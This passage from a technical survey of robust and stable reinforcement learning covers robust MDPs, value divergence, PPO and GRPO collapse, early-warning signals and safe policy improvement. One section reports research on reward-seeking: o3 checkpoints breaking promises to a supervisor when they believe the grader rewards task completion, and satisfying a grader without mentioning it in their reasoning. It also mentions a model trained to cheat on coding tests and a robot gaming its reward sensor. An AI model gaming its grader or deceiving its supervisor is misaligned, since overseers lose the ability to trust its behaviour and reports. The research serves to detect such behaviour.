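Dropping such assumptions altogether makes the problem very hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that for arbitrary uncertainty sets, even approximating one policy's worst-case return is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the problem can be NP-hard for convex sets too. A designer therefore often has to allow for some impossible worst cases to compute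 a policy at all.

### Robustness as a penalty on the policy

A planner can handle errors in the reward with less computation. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that planning for the worst reward in a set is the same as planning with the original rewards minus a penalty that depends on the policy. If the errors in a state lie in a Euclidean ball of radius α, the penalty is α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities.

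Take a single decision between two actions with estimated rewards of 1 and 0.8, and errors within a ball of radius 0.5.

1. An agent that takes the first action with probability p expects a reward of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.2p.
2. Errors e₁ and e₂ change this by p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂. Since e₁² + e₂² can't exceed 0.25, the largest possible reduction is 0.5 × √(p² + (1 − p)²).
3. The agent therefore maximises 0.8 + 0.2p − 0.5 × √(p² + (1 − p)²). The slope of this expression is zero at p ≈ 0.647.

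| Chance of taking the first action | Expected reward if the estimates are right | Penalty | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At the best mix, the worst errors are about −0.44 and −0.24. They lower both rewards to 0.56, so the agent would gain nothing by favouring either action. If the estimates were right, the protection lowers the expected reward by 0.07.

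Mixing the two actions helps only because the ball limits the two reward errors jointly. If each reward could be 0.5 too high regardless of the error in the other, every policy would lose 0.5 in the worst case, and the agent should always take the first action.

Many algorithms already use penalties of this kind for other reasons. SAC adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and language-model training often penalises the KL divergence from the starting model. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) shows that the entropy bonus protects against certain errors in rewards and transitions. Derman and colleagues object that the analysis treats the two kinds of error separately, and that the link to transition errors is weak and holds only for specific uncertainty sets.

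The sets that match these common penalties are strange, which limits the practical value of the equivalence. For the KL penalty with a weight of 1, the true reward for an action minus the observed one can be anything from ln(d/π) upwards, where d is the starting model's probability for the action and π is the current one. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, the penalty protects against its observed reward being up to 0.69 too high. If training has halved the probability, the set includes only true rewards at least 0.69 higher than the observed one. Because the set changes with the policy, a designer can't use it to predict which reward errors the model will withstand.

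Conversely, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards, there is a single reward for which training with an entropy bonus gives the robust policy. The proof constructs that reward from the logarithm of the robust policy, so finding the reward this way requires solving the robust problem first.

Derman and colleagues extended their method to errors in the transitions, where the penalty also depends on the value estimates. On a 5-by-5 grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with ordinary robust optimisation, and both methods gave the same values. Finding a good policy took 0.03 seconds instead of roughly 100.

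However, the convergence proof requires the transition errors to be small. For 25 states and γ = 0.9, the radius must stay below about 0.022, which allows only 1.6 percentage points of probability to move from one next state to another. This is far less than the 20 points in the wet-shortcut example.

### What each family of methods assumes

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts robust methods by what is uncertain and how adversarial the errors are. What a method requires in advance matters just as much to a designer choosing between them. Two methods in the table train in altered simulators. Domain randomisation varies physical properties, such as friction, between episodes, and robust adversarial RL (RARL) trains a second agent to push the robot off course.

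| Method | What may be wrong | When | How large the error may be | What the designer must have | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate reward | Rewards, at random | Training | Any rates that leave the confusion matrix with an inverse | The error rates | Q-learning finds the optimal values in a finite MDP |
| Truncated averages | Rewards, with extreme values | Training | Variance may be infinite | A measure of how heavy the tails are | A limit on regret |
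| Corruption budgets | Rewards and transitions, through attacks | Training | A total of C, small compared with the number of episodes | In the best versions, not even C | Regret of about √T + C, before factors for problem size |
| Decoupled feedback | Rewards, systematically | Training | At most q corrupt states | Reports on each state from a safe state or from more than 2q others | The agent eventually learns the true rewards |
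| Smoothness penalty, ATLA, WocaR-RL | Observations | Deployment | Up to ε at each step | ε, and true states during training | Proofs for some single actions, but no useful one for the whole return |
| Certificates with added noise | Observations | Deployment | A total budget per episode | The finished policy and sample episodes | A minimum return, with 99% confidence |
| Robust MDP | Transitions or rewards | Between planning and use | Anything in a rectangular set | The set | The best worst-case return |
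| Norm penalty on the policy | Rewards | Between planning and use | A ball of radius α | A model of the environment, and α | The same as for the robust MDP |
| Domain randomisation, RARL | Physical dynamics | Deployment | Roughly the range used in training | An adjustable simulator | None beyond test results |

Most of the strong guarantees are for small problems or simple learners. The methods that train large networks mainly rely on tests.

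### Does protection carry over?

The same amount of noise can have very different effects depending on where it enters. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* compares results from noise tests that Gu and colleagues ran on their simulated running robot. At a standard deviation of 0.1, noise in the observations at test time cut the return by 84%, and noise in the actions cut it by 34%. Noise in the rewards during training raised the later, noise-free return by 18%.

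Protection can also be specific to one kind of change. The same comparison covers methods that train a simulated robot hand to cope with visual changes. In the original scene, SGQN succeeded on about 89% of attempts and PIE-G on about 86%. With strongly altered colours, SGQN's success rate fell to 32% and PIE-G's to 60%. When the camera moved a long way, SGQN succeeded on 51% of attempts and PIE-G on 16%.

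Gu and colleagues' tests changed only the environment, so they provide little evidence about whether a method robust to one kind of uncertainty is robust to others. In one test, a robot arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together. RSC, a method designed for misleading correlations like this one, stayed stable and did better than ATLA, which trains against false observations.

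In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest comparison of robust and standard algorithms so far. They trained both kinds without the benchmark's disturbances, though some robust methods create their own during training. They then froze the policies and tested them on the same set of errors. The main comparison covered 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms across 220 combinations of error type and size, with five training seeds. On a scale where 100 is a fixed reference return for each task, the robust methods averaged 10.3 points more than the standard ones under the mildest errors and 5.1 points more under the most severe.

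Some methods also protected against errors they weren't designed for. A version of ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty, designed for false observations, also did best when the errors were in the actions. SAC with domain randomisation did best under changed physics, as intended, but also when actions were delayed. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that the error a method is meant to handle doesn't reliably predict where it does best.

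Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on. Compared only with their own base algorithms, the two groups that learn by interacting with the environment gained 5.5 and 6.6 points. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset gained less. Those that generate future trajectories with a learned model scored 9.8 points above the standard average but only 2.5 above their own base algorithm (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9).

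The strongest method of each type fell below half its undisturbed score on both tasks that combined several errors. Each combination lowered scores more than any of its component errors did alone.

A policy can also earn a high return while violating safety limits. In a drawer-opening task, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR, a method with safety constraints. But SPiDR kept the strain on the robot's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation never did.

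None of the methods in the library is designed to handle errors in the reward, and a frozen policy no longer learns from rewards. The benchmark therefore can't show whether training against false observations helps a learner whose rewards are wrong. Such training might even hurt, because a weighting like CAR-DQN's could amplify a false reward.

### A solution and the training that should reach it

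In every row of the comparison of methods, the uncertain quantity belongs to the environment or to the data. For a robust MDP, the theorem says what the best worst-case return is and which policy achieves it. A neural network in training may be far from that policy:

worst-case return of the trained policy = best worst-case return − shortfall from training

The robust MDP's guarantee fixes the first term on the right and leaves the second open.

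The two-action example shows how large the second term can be. Suppose a learner starts by choosing each action with equal probability and follows the gradient of the worst-case objective. With correct updates, it ends up taking the first action 65% of the time, which has a worst-case value of 0.56. If a fault reverses the sign of most updates, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the learner moves towards always taking the second action, which has a worst-case value of only 0.30. A larger ball wouldn't help, because the fault isn't an error in the rewards.

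Robust training can add to the shortfall, as it did for the PPO agents that barely learned when attacked during training. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts the size of the uncertainty set during training, on the hypothesis that this is more stable than starting with a large set.

A certificate partly avoids the problem because it applies to the policy that training produced. A designer could certify each checkpoint and notice when the guaranteed return falls. Each certification would require many simulated episodes, and it would reveal the damage without showing whether the next update is sound.

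Researchers have proved that training approaches the solution for some algorithms. Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges, given a finite MDP and the right error rates. The planning method of Derman and colleagues converges at a geometric rate if the transition errors are small enough. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) proves that its estimates approach the robust values with high probability. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers a learner that gets its data from one continuing run and estimates values as a weighted sum of given features. It also describes an earlier algorithm that has a convergence proof only for tables of values. The evidence for that algorithm's neural-network version is experimental.

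*Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) also proves convergence for a simple policy with linear scores, but tests a neural network only empirically. According to the paper, the first general algorithm proved to converge globally on such worst-case problems dates from 2023.

These proofs partly answer the criticism that robust methods ignore the learning process, because they show where a particular sequence of updates leads. They hold under conditions on the learning rate, the data and the form of the estimates, and they assume that the learner carries out each update as specified. Randomly reversing the learner's advantages violates that last assumption, and the proofs provide no way for the learner to detect the violation.

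## How learning itself becomes unreliable

Learning can go wrong even when every reward and observation is correct and the learner carries out each update as specified. Whether that makes the learner unreliable depends on what people expect of it. Researchers use "reliable" or "stable" for at least four different things:

- **Bounded updates:** the learner's estimates and parameters don't run off towards infinity.
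- **Real improvement:** on average, the policy collects more true reward after an update than before it.
- **Agreement between runs:** repeating the training with another random seed gives a similar result.
- **The right goal:** training strengthens the behaviour the designers wanted, including in situations it didn't cover.

A learner can pass some of these tests and fail others. The house robot's estimates stay bounded and it settles in the shower on nearly every run, but its true return is close to zero. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each game level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Its true return rose throughout training, and the mistake matters only in a level where the coin is somewhere else.

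Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different results. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on household tasks in a text world, and also trained it to predict what it would observe next. One run reached a success rate of 85%, compared with 45% without the prediction training. Two other runs, identical except for the seed, fell to zero, one after reaching 72%.

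### A value that grows by itself

Updates can grow without bound even with only two states and no noise. Suppose a learner stores a single number, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the state that follows it as 2w. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 is correct. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and the learner updates only the first state.

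1. The target for the first state is 0 + 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w.
2. The TD error is 1.8w − w = 0.8w.
3. The update adds 0.1 × 0.8w = 0.08w, so w becomes 1.08w.
4. The second state's estimate depends on the same number, so it rises too, and the next target is higher still.

If w starts at 1, it is about 10 after 30 updates and about 2,200 after 100. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same growth still happens but takes nearly ten times as long. The corrections for noisy rewards wouldn't help either, because the rewards are already right.

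Three ingredients combine to cause the growth, and removing any one of them stops it.

| Change to the example | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | w grows by 8% per update |
| Use the actual return, 0, as the target | w shrinks by 10% per update |
| Store a separate value for each state | The first estimate settles at 0.9 times the second, which doesn't move |
| Update the second state equally often, with the episode ending after it | w shrinks by about 35% per pair of updates |

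The first ingredient is bootstrapping, or using the learner's own predictions as targets. The second is function approximation, where states share parameters, so changing one state's estimate also changes others. The third is training on states in different proportions from those in which the policy would visit them. In this example, an agent that always went from the first state to the second would update both equally often, but w starts growing again once the learner updates the first state seven or more times for each update of the second. Such an imbalance can arise when a learner trains on stored experience from an older policy. Researchers call the combination of these three ingredients the deadly triad.

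Deep reinforcement learning often uses all three ingredients, and its data also keep changing. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out that each change to the policy alters the states and rewards the learner will see next. Errors in the learner's predictions compound and can cause runaway values or policy collapse.

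### Dormant units and exploding values

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that value estimates sometimes grew out of control in simulated robots trained with SAC. They used very wide critics, with 2,048 units per layer, and made several updates for each step in the environment, a common way to learn more from the same data. They stopped a run when the critic's loss passed 100 million or its average value estimate passed a million. With four updates per step on Walker2d, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed hit one of these limits within 80,000 steps.

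Runaway values are easy to confuse with loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on changing targets becomes less able to learn new ones. The usual signs of plasticity loss are dormant units, which barely respond to any input, and a falling effective rank, meaning the network uses fewer independent features. Earlier studies have found loss of plasticity in on-policy agents, the family that includes PPO, so it doesn't depend on stored experience.

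These signs are less alarming than they look. On HalfCheetah with 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet the agent's return was still rising at 60,000 steps and no run reached the limits. The dormancy probably hurt performance somewhat, because periodically resetting the critic gave a higher return on all six seeds that Bu and colleagues ran both with and without resets. A longer run, to 200,000 steps, ended below half its best return without reaching the limits, so a run can deteriorate badly while its values stay bounded.

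Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, kept updates bounded and eliminated the explosion on Walker2d, but it also made the agents much worse at walking. None of the 32 runs with normalisation hit the limits, compared with 17 of 32 without it. In the 15 pairs where neither run hit the limits, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without.

### A single oversized step

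PPO can collapse suddenly during training, even though its clipping is meant to prevent large changes to the policy. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while training agents on HalfCheetah. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and the related algorithm TD3 kept learning. All three had similar returns before the spike, so an agent's returns are a poor guide to how close its training is to failure.

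One likely reason is that clipping takes effect only after the policy has left the permitted range, so it doesn't limit the size of the step that takes it out. Suppose the household robot cleans with probability 0.5, and an ordinary update raises the log-odds of cleaning by 0.1, which makes the probability 0.525. At 100 times the learning rate, the same update raises the log-odds by 10, and the probability becomes 0.99995. The ratio of new to old probability is then about 2, well above the limit of 1.2. For an action with a positive advantage, clipping now sets the gradient to zero, so that action neither pushes the policy further nor brings it back. The robot tries something else only about once in 22,000 decisions, so it collects almost no evidence that could correct a mistake.

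SAC and TD3 also learn from stored experience, which may have helped them recover. But learning from stored experience also contributes to runaway value estimates, so an algorithm that withstands one kind of failure may be more prone to another.

### When protection causes the instability

Robust training can add its own instability because it puts an adversary inside the learning process. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied this in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the controls, and costs are squared quantities. RARL, in which the agent and an adversary take turns to improve, could easily make the controlled system unstable. It could learn a destabilising policy if the starting policy was not already robust enough to withstand the adversary.

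A small example shows why the starting policy matters. A controller tries to keep an error x at zero, and an adversary adds a push w at each step. The adversary scores x² − 100w² per step, so it gains from large errors but loses points for its pushes.

- The first controller removes 5% of the error at each step. A push of w = 0.05x cancels this and holds the error constant. The adversary gains x² and pays 0.25x², so it profits by 0.75x² at every step, for ever. With a slightly harder push, the error grows without limit.
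- The second controller removes half of the error at each step. Holding the error constant now takes a push of 0.5x, which costs 25x² to gain x², so the adversary has no reason to do it.

Both controllers are stable without an adversary, and both would pass ordinary tests. But an adversary trained against the first one learns to destabilise the system, and the controller's next update then has to start from an unstable system. Zhang, Hu and Başar proposed a different order of updates and proved that it reaches the best robust policy while staying stable, if it starts from a controller like the second.

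Their proof covers linear systems, so it doesn't explain why the PPO agents described earlier barely learned when half their training steps were attacked. Those agents may have received too little useful experience. But both failures fit Schott and colleagues' argument for matching the strength of attacks to what the agent can handle.

Methods for stabilising updates can also backfire. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the mismatch between training and inference in language models. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. Both programs use the same parameters, but small numerical differences make their probabilities slightly different. If the training program gives a token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 0.5 and the generating program gives it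 0.4, the ratio is 1.25. The mismatch is the standard deviation of this ratio over all the tokens in a training step, and would be zero if the two programs agreed exactly.

The mismatch grew during training, although numerical differences should stay roughly constant. Dong and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. They varied the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.28 and found that the mismatch grew faster when clipping was stronger. They attribute this to clipping removing some tokens from the update, so that the remaining tokens train the model on a slightly different objective from the one its designers specified. Clipping whole answers instead of single tokens did not produce the same growth. Reweighting tokens to correct for the mismatch slowed but did not stop its growth, and it improved validation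 scores.

### A tiny reward at full strength

GRPO's normalisation provides a more dramatic example. In another part of the study of household tasks, Wang rewarded agents for correctly predicting their next observation. A program checked every prediction, so these rewards contained no errors. They were also small, adding or subtracting at most 0.1 over a whole episode, compared with 10 for completing the task.

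The trouble came from groups in which every attempt failed. If four failed attempts earn extra rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1.73, as if it were the only right answer in the group. Making the extra rewards ten times smaller doesn't change this advantage, because the standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks by the same factor. Wang's software normalised over up to 200 steps at once, which allowed larger advantages, and the measured ones reached between 5 and 9 in absolute value.

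The agents therefore learned to be predictable. They drifted towards familiar situations and completed fewer tasks, which produced more groups where every attempt failed. All eleven runs that kept this reward and the standard normalisation collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents' predictions became perfectly accurate while their success rate fell to about zero. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the final success rate was 1.0%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised it to 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% for an agent without the extra reward.

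The updates were bounded throughout, and the observed reward for prediction was accurate. The collapse came from how the algorithm combined a small, correct reward with a large one that the agent rarely earned.

### Warnings issued in advance

Many quantities change before training fails, but most of them also change in successful runs. To test a warning sign, researchers have to set the rule in advance, apply it to new runs, and count the false alarms as well as the failures it catches. Bu and colleagues (2026) and Wang (2026) both did this.

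Bu and colleagues measured how fast the critic's values grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000 by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their average size and taking its slope. They chose this window using one set of runs, before collecting the others. They set the alarm threshold on some seeds and tested it on the rest.

Wang's rule raises an alarm when three conditions hold at once: the policy has become less random, predictions are at least 95% accurate, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. The first two are normal in a model that is learning well, but combined with very long episodes they signal failure, because the agent isn't finishing its tasks. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and kept them fixed when testing the rule on others.

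| Warning | Failures caught | False alarms in healthy runs | Time from warning to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value growth, Walker2d | 22 of 31 | 6 of 33 | About 45,000 environment steps on average |
| Value growth, Ant | 10 of 11 | 1 of 21 | About 34,000 environment steps on average |
| Wang's three conditions | 3 of 3 | At most 1 of 11 | 73, 53 and 13 training steps |

The averages for value growth cover all failed runs, including those the threshold missed. They follow from the number of steps a perfect alarm at step 15,000 would have saved.

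Early growth predicts which runs will fail better than it predicts when they will fail. Across pairs of one failed run and one surviving run, the failed run had the faster early growth 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% of the time on Ant. But extending the early growth as a straight line predicts failure a median of 32,000 steps too soon on Walker2d, because growth later slows. A high value doesn't reliably indicate failure either, since 18 of the 33 surviving Walker2d runs ended at or above the lowest value at which any run had failed. The share of dormant units gave no useful warning on either task.

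The forecast is of limited use. "Failure" here means that the critic's loss exploded, and on Ant no run with these settings earned a positive return, so the sharpest forecast concerns agents that weren't learning the task anyway. With TD3, the signal predicted failure no better than chance. With ordinary networks of 256 units per layer, none of 24 Walker2d runs failed within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per environment step. Each combination of task and settings also needs its own threshold, and setting one requires examples of earlier failures.

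Wang's perfect score is based on only three collapses. A rule that catches half of all collapses would catch all three one time in eight. One false alarm in eleven runs is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 40%. That alarm may not have been false, since the run scored below its baseline in a later evaluation.

A warning also has to come while the run can still be saved. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate began to decline steadily around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Withdrawing the prediction reward before the decline began left the agent with a success rate of 40%, but nothing tried after the collapse worked. Wang removed the faulty normalisation 70 steps into one collapse, and the next 11 evaluations all gave a success rate of zero. If collapse means the first score of zero, a warning 13 steps ahead may come too late to save the run.

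The rule would probably also miss the failed 8-billion-parameter runs described at the start of this section. Those agents collapsed without any reward for prediction. In the run that Wang describes in most detail, the model's responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36, and episodes did not lengthen to the maximum.

### Patterns found afterwards

Other signals studied in 2026 are known to be connected with collapse, but the evidence that they predict it is weaker. One is the growing mismatch between training and inference. Dong and colleagues' experiments explain what causes this mismatch, not how often it grows in runs that end well.

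In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) treat a language model's answers to the same question as one strategy if training on one of them makes the others more likely. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two related methods concentrate probability on a single strategy. They also prove that good accuracy on varied questions requires several strategies. Accuracy should therefore remain good while strategies disappear, and then fall abruptly.

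Their index turns this into a number. For each answer i, let v_i be the direction in which the network's outputs would have to change to make that answer more likely. The index is

‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²

For two answers with vectors of equal length, the index is 1 if the vectors are at right angles, 2 if they point the same way, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues measured the index on two models before reinforcement learning and set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level. In GRPO training, the index crossed this threshold early, well before accuracy fell.

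This threshold at least comes from models that hadn't collapsed. But all the standard training methods eventually collapsed in the main comparison, so those runs can't show how often a healthy run would cross the threshold. If the readings follow a bell curve, chance variation alone would exceed it about once in 740 independent checks, and a long run may involve more checks than that. An early crossing also gives little idea of when the collapse will happen.

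*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, by YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), concerns the policy's entropy, or randomness. Suppose a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.33. If training rewards the unlikely word and raises its probability to 0.2, the entropy rises to 0.50. YSS and colleagues estimated how much every such update changed the entropy and added up the estimates. Until the reward collapsed, the total followed the measured entropy fairly closely, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95 in four combinations of model and dataset. In all four, entropy rose sharply during the collapse.

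These four settings were chosen because training collapsed in them, so the correlations can't be used to estimate how often entropy rises harmlessly. Filtering the updates gave stronger evidence that rising entropy contributes to the collapse. When the updates that raised entropy most were left out, all four runs stayed stable until the experiment ended. When the updates that lowered it most were left out as well, all four collapsed earlier than with no filter, in one case at about 250 steps instead of 500.

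Wang's rule, by contrast, requires entropy to have fallen. The two findings are compatible because agents that become perfectly predictable fail differently from models that become increasingly erratic. But an alarm set only for rising entropy, or only for falling entropy, would miss one of these failures.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tried to get round this by combining many measurements, such as performance, gradients and the state of the optimiser, into one description of the training process. Before runs collapsed, this description drifted away from that of stable runs. They say they found the pattern by looking back from known collapses, and that it isn't a forecast. Another of their signals, the agreement between gradients from different batches, is even less useful as a warning, because it fell sharply just after they had disturbed the training, when the damage had already begun.

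### Smooth progress towards the wrong goal

A learner that is acquiring the wrong goal may trigger none of these alarms. Its value estimates are bounded, its reward rises, and different seeds may well produce similar results. Højmark and colleagues studied a case that matters for language models, which they call reward-seeking, where a model learns to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, such a model behaves exactly like one with the right goal, so neither its rewards nor its behaviour in training reveals the problem.

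To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and papers, according to which the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

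Telling the model in its instructions what the grader prefers works less well, because a capable model may suspect a test. Giving two copies of the model opposite sets of documents also helps to separate the effect of the grader from the effect of reading so much about honesty, since both copies have read about it.

In the main honesty test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model breaks its promise. Both checkpoints come from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

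| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believes about the grader. In 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, the model's tendency to side with the grader also increased during training, while its tendency to side with other authorities, such as users or developers, changed little.

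The method worked on models whose goals were known, according to a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). The researchers trained one model to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest effect for the authority it had learned to please. A model that others had trained to cheat on coding tests sided with the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

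Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so in at least some cases they did so without mentioning it.

The results don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. The trend varied between tests, and at the early checkpoint both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, so the documents changed more than its beliefs about the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, and nobody has yet established which difference matters.

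Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures behind such changes, and tests it on several training set-ups. The aim is to measure which traits training favours, instead of arguing about which it ought to favour, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait.

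*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each kind has its own habit that earns the reward. Training can reinforce each habit at most 100 times. But the strategy of working out what the grader rewards can succeed at every kind of task, so training can reinforce it up to 10,000 times. In the simplified model, this strategy can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough.

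Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and a perfect grader would reinforce it as much as reward-seeking, which means aiming for whatever the grader rewards. Reward-seeking earns more whenever a model can predict that the grader will reward something other than what the user wants. Random errors that nobody can predict favour neither strategy, but a systematic fault, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word, favours reward-seeking each time it occurs.

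## Learners that monitor and slow their own updates

In principle, a learner could respond on its own to warning signs of a failing training run, by slowing its updates or refusing to make them. Zhang, Su and Li built a learner of this kind. They argued that robust methods deal with unreliable data but give the learner no explicit way to judge whether its own learning is currently reliable.

Taken literally, the criticism applies to many of the methods described so far. A surrogate reward corrects noisy reward readings and a smoothness penalty steadies actions, but neither measures how well learning is going. However, other branches of reinforcement learning and control had ways to limit or refuse updates long before 2026.

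### Limiting the size of a step

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, restricted how far one update can move the policy. PPO's clipping is a simpler way to pursue the same aim. They start from an estimate L of the new policy's return. It uses the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's advantages, and it assumes that the agent will visit each state as often as before. That assumption gets worse the more the policy changes, so the guarantee subtracts a penalty:

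return of the new policy ≥ L − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] × α²

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. A learner that maximises the right-hand side never gets worse, because it can always leave the policy unchanged, which incurs no penalty and does not lower the return.

With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 39,600, so the penalty is large even for small updates. An update with α = 0.01 needs a predicted gain of about 4 before the formula guarantees any improvement. Schulman and colleagues therefore cap the average KL divergence between the old and new policies instead, which allows larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that the performance lost in such a step has a worst-case limit, which depends on the size of the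 cap.

The improvement guarantee assumes exact advantages. If a fault reverses their signs, L predicts a gain when the return will fall, and the learner keeps taking small steps in the wrong direction. The guarantee also covers only the observed return. Even with exact advantages, it would lead the house robot to the shower that short-circuits its reward sensor, and the observed return would never fall along the way. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to language models trained with verifiers, where it guarantees improvement in the verifier's score, whether or not the verifier is correct.

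### Refusing an update

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, gave the learner the option of proposing no new policy at all. The designer chooses a minimum return and an acceptable error rate δ, such as 5%. The method then works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to find a single candidate policy.
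3. It estimates the candidate's return from the test episodes, even though an older policy produced them. To do so, it multiplies each episode's return by the probability that the candidate would take the same actions, divided by the probability under the older policy.
4. It calculates a lower limit on the candidate's return, with 95% confidence if δ is 5%. If the limit reaches the designer's minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

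Separate test data matter because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck.

Suppose each episode is a single decision in the kitchen, where the household robot earns 1 for cleaning and 0 for waiting. The old policy cleans half the time and the candidate cleans 80% of the time. Each cleaning episode then counts as 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each waiting episode counts as 0. If the robot cleaned in half of the test episodes, the estimated return is 0.8. The table shows the lower limit from two of the methods Thomas and colleagues tried. The t-test, unlike the strict limit, assumes that averages follow a bell curve.

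| Test episodes | Estimate | Lower limit, t-test | Lower limit, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.48 | Below 0 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

If the minimum is the old policy's return of 0.5, the t-test rejects the candidate after 20 episodes and accepts it after 100. Under the strict limit, accepting the candidate takes more than 100 episodes.

Real tasks need far more data, because the probability ratios multiply over an episode. If a candidate makes each of 1,000 actions 1% more likely, the episode's weight is about 21,000, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

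The guarantee also weakens with repetition. The original paper bounded the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 5%, that bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. PPO training usually takes many more updates than that.

Even so, eleven years earlier, this method did much of what Zhang, Su and Li describe as missing. It explicitly checks whether the evidence supports the current change. It should also withstand their sign-flipping fault, because the separate test would reject nearly all of the bad candidates the fault produced. It does not protect against the shower, because the test episodes contain the same false rewards as the training episodes.

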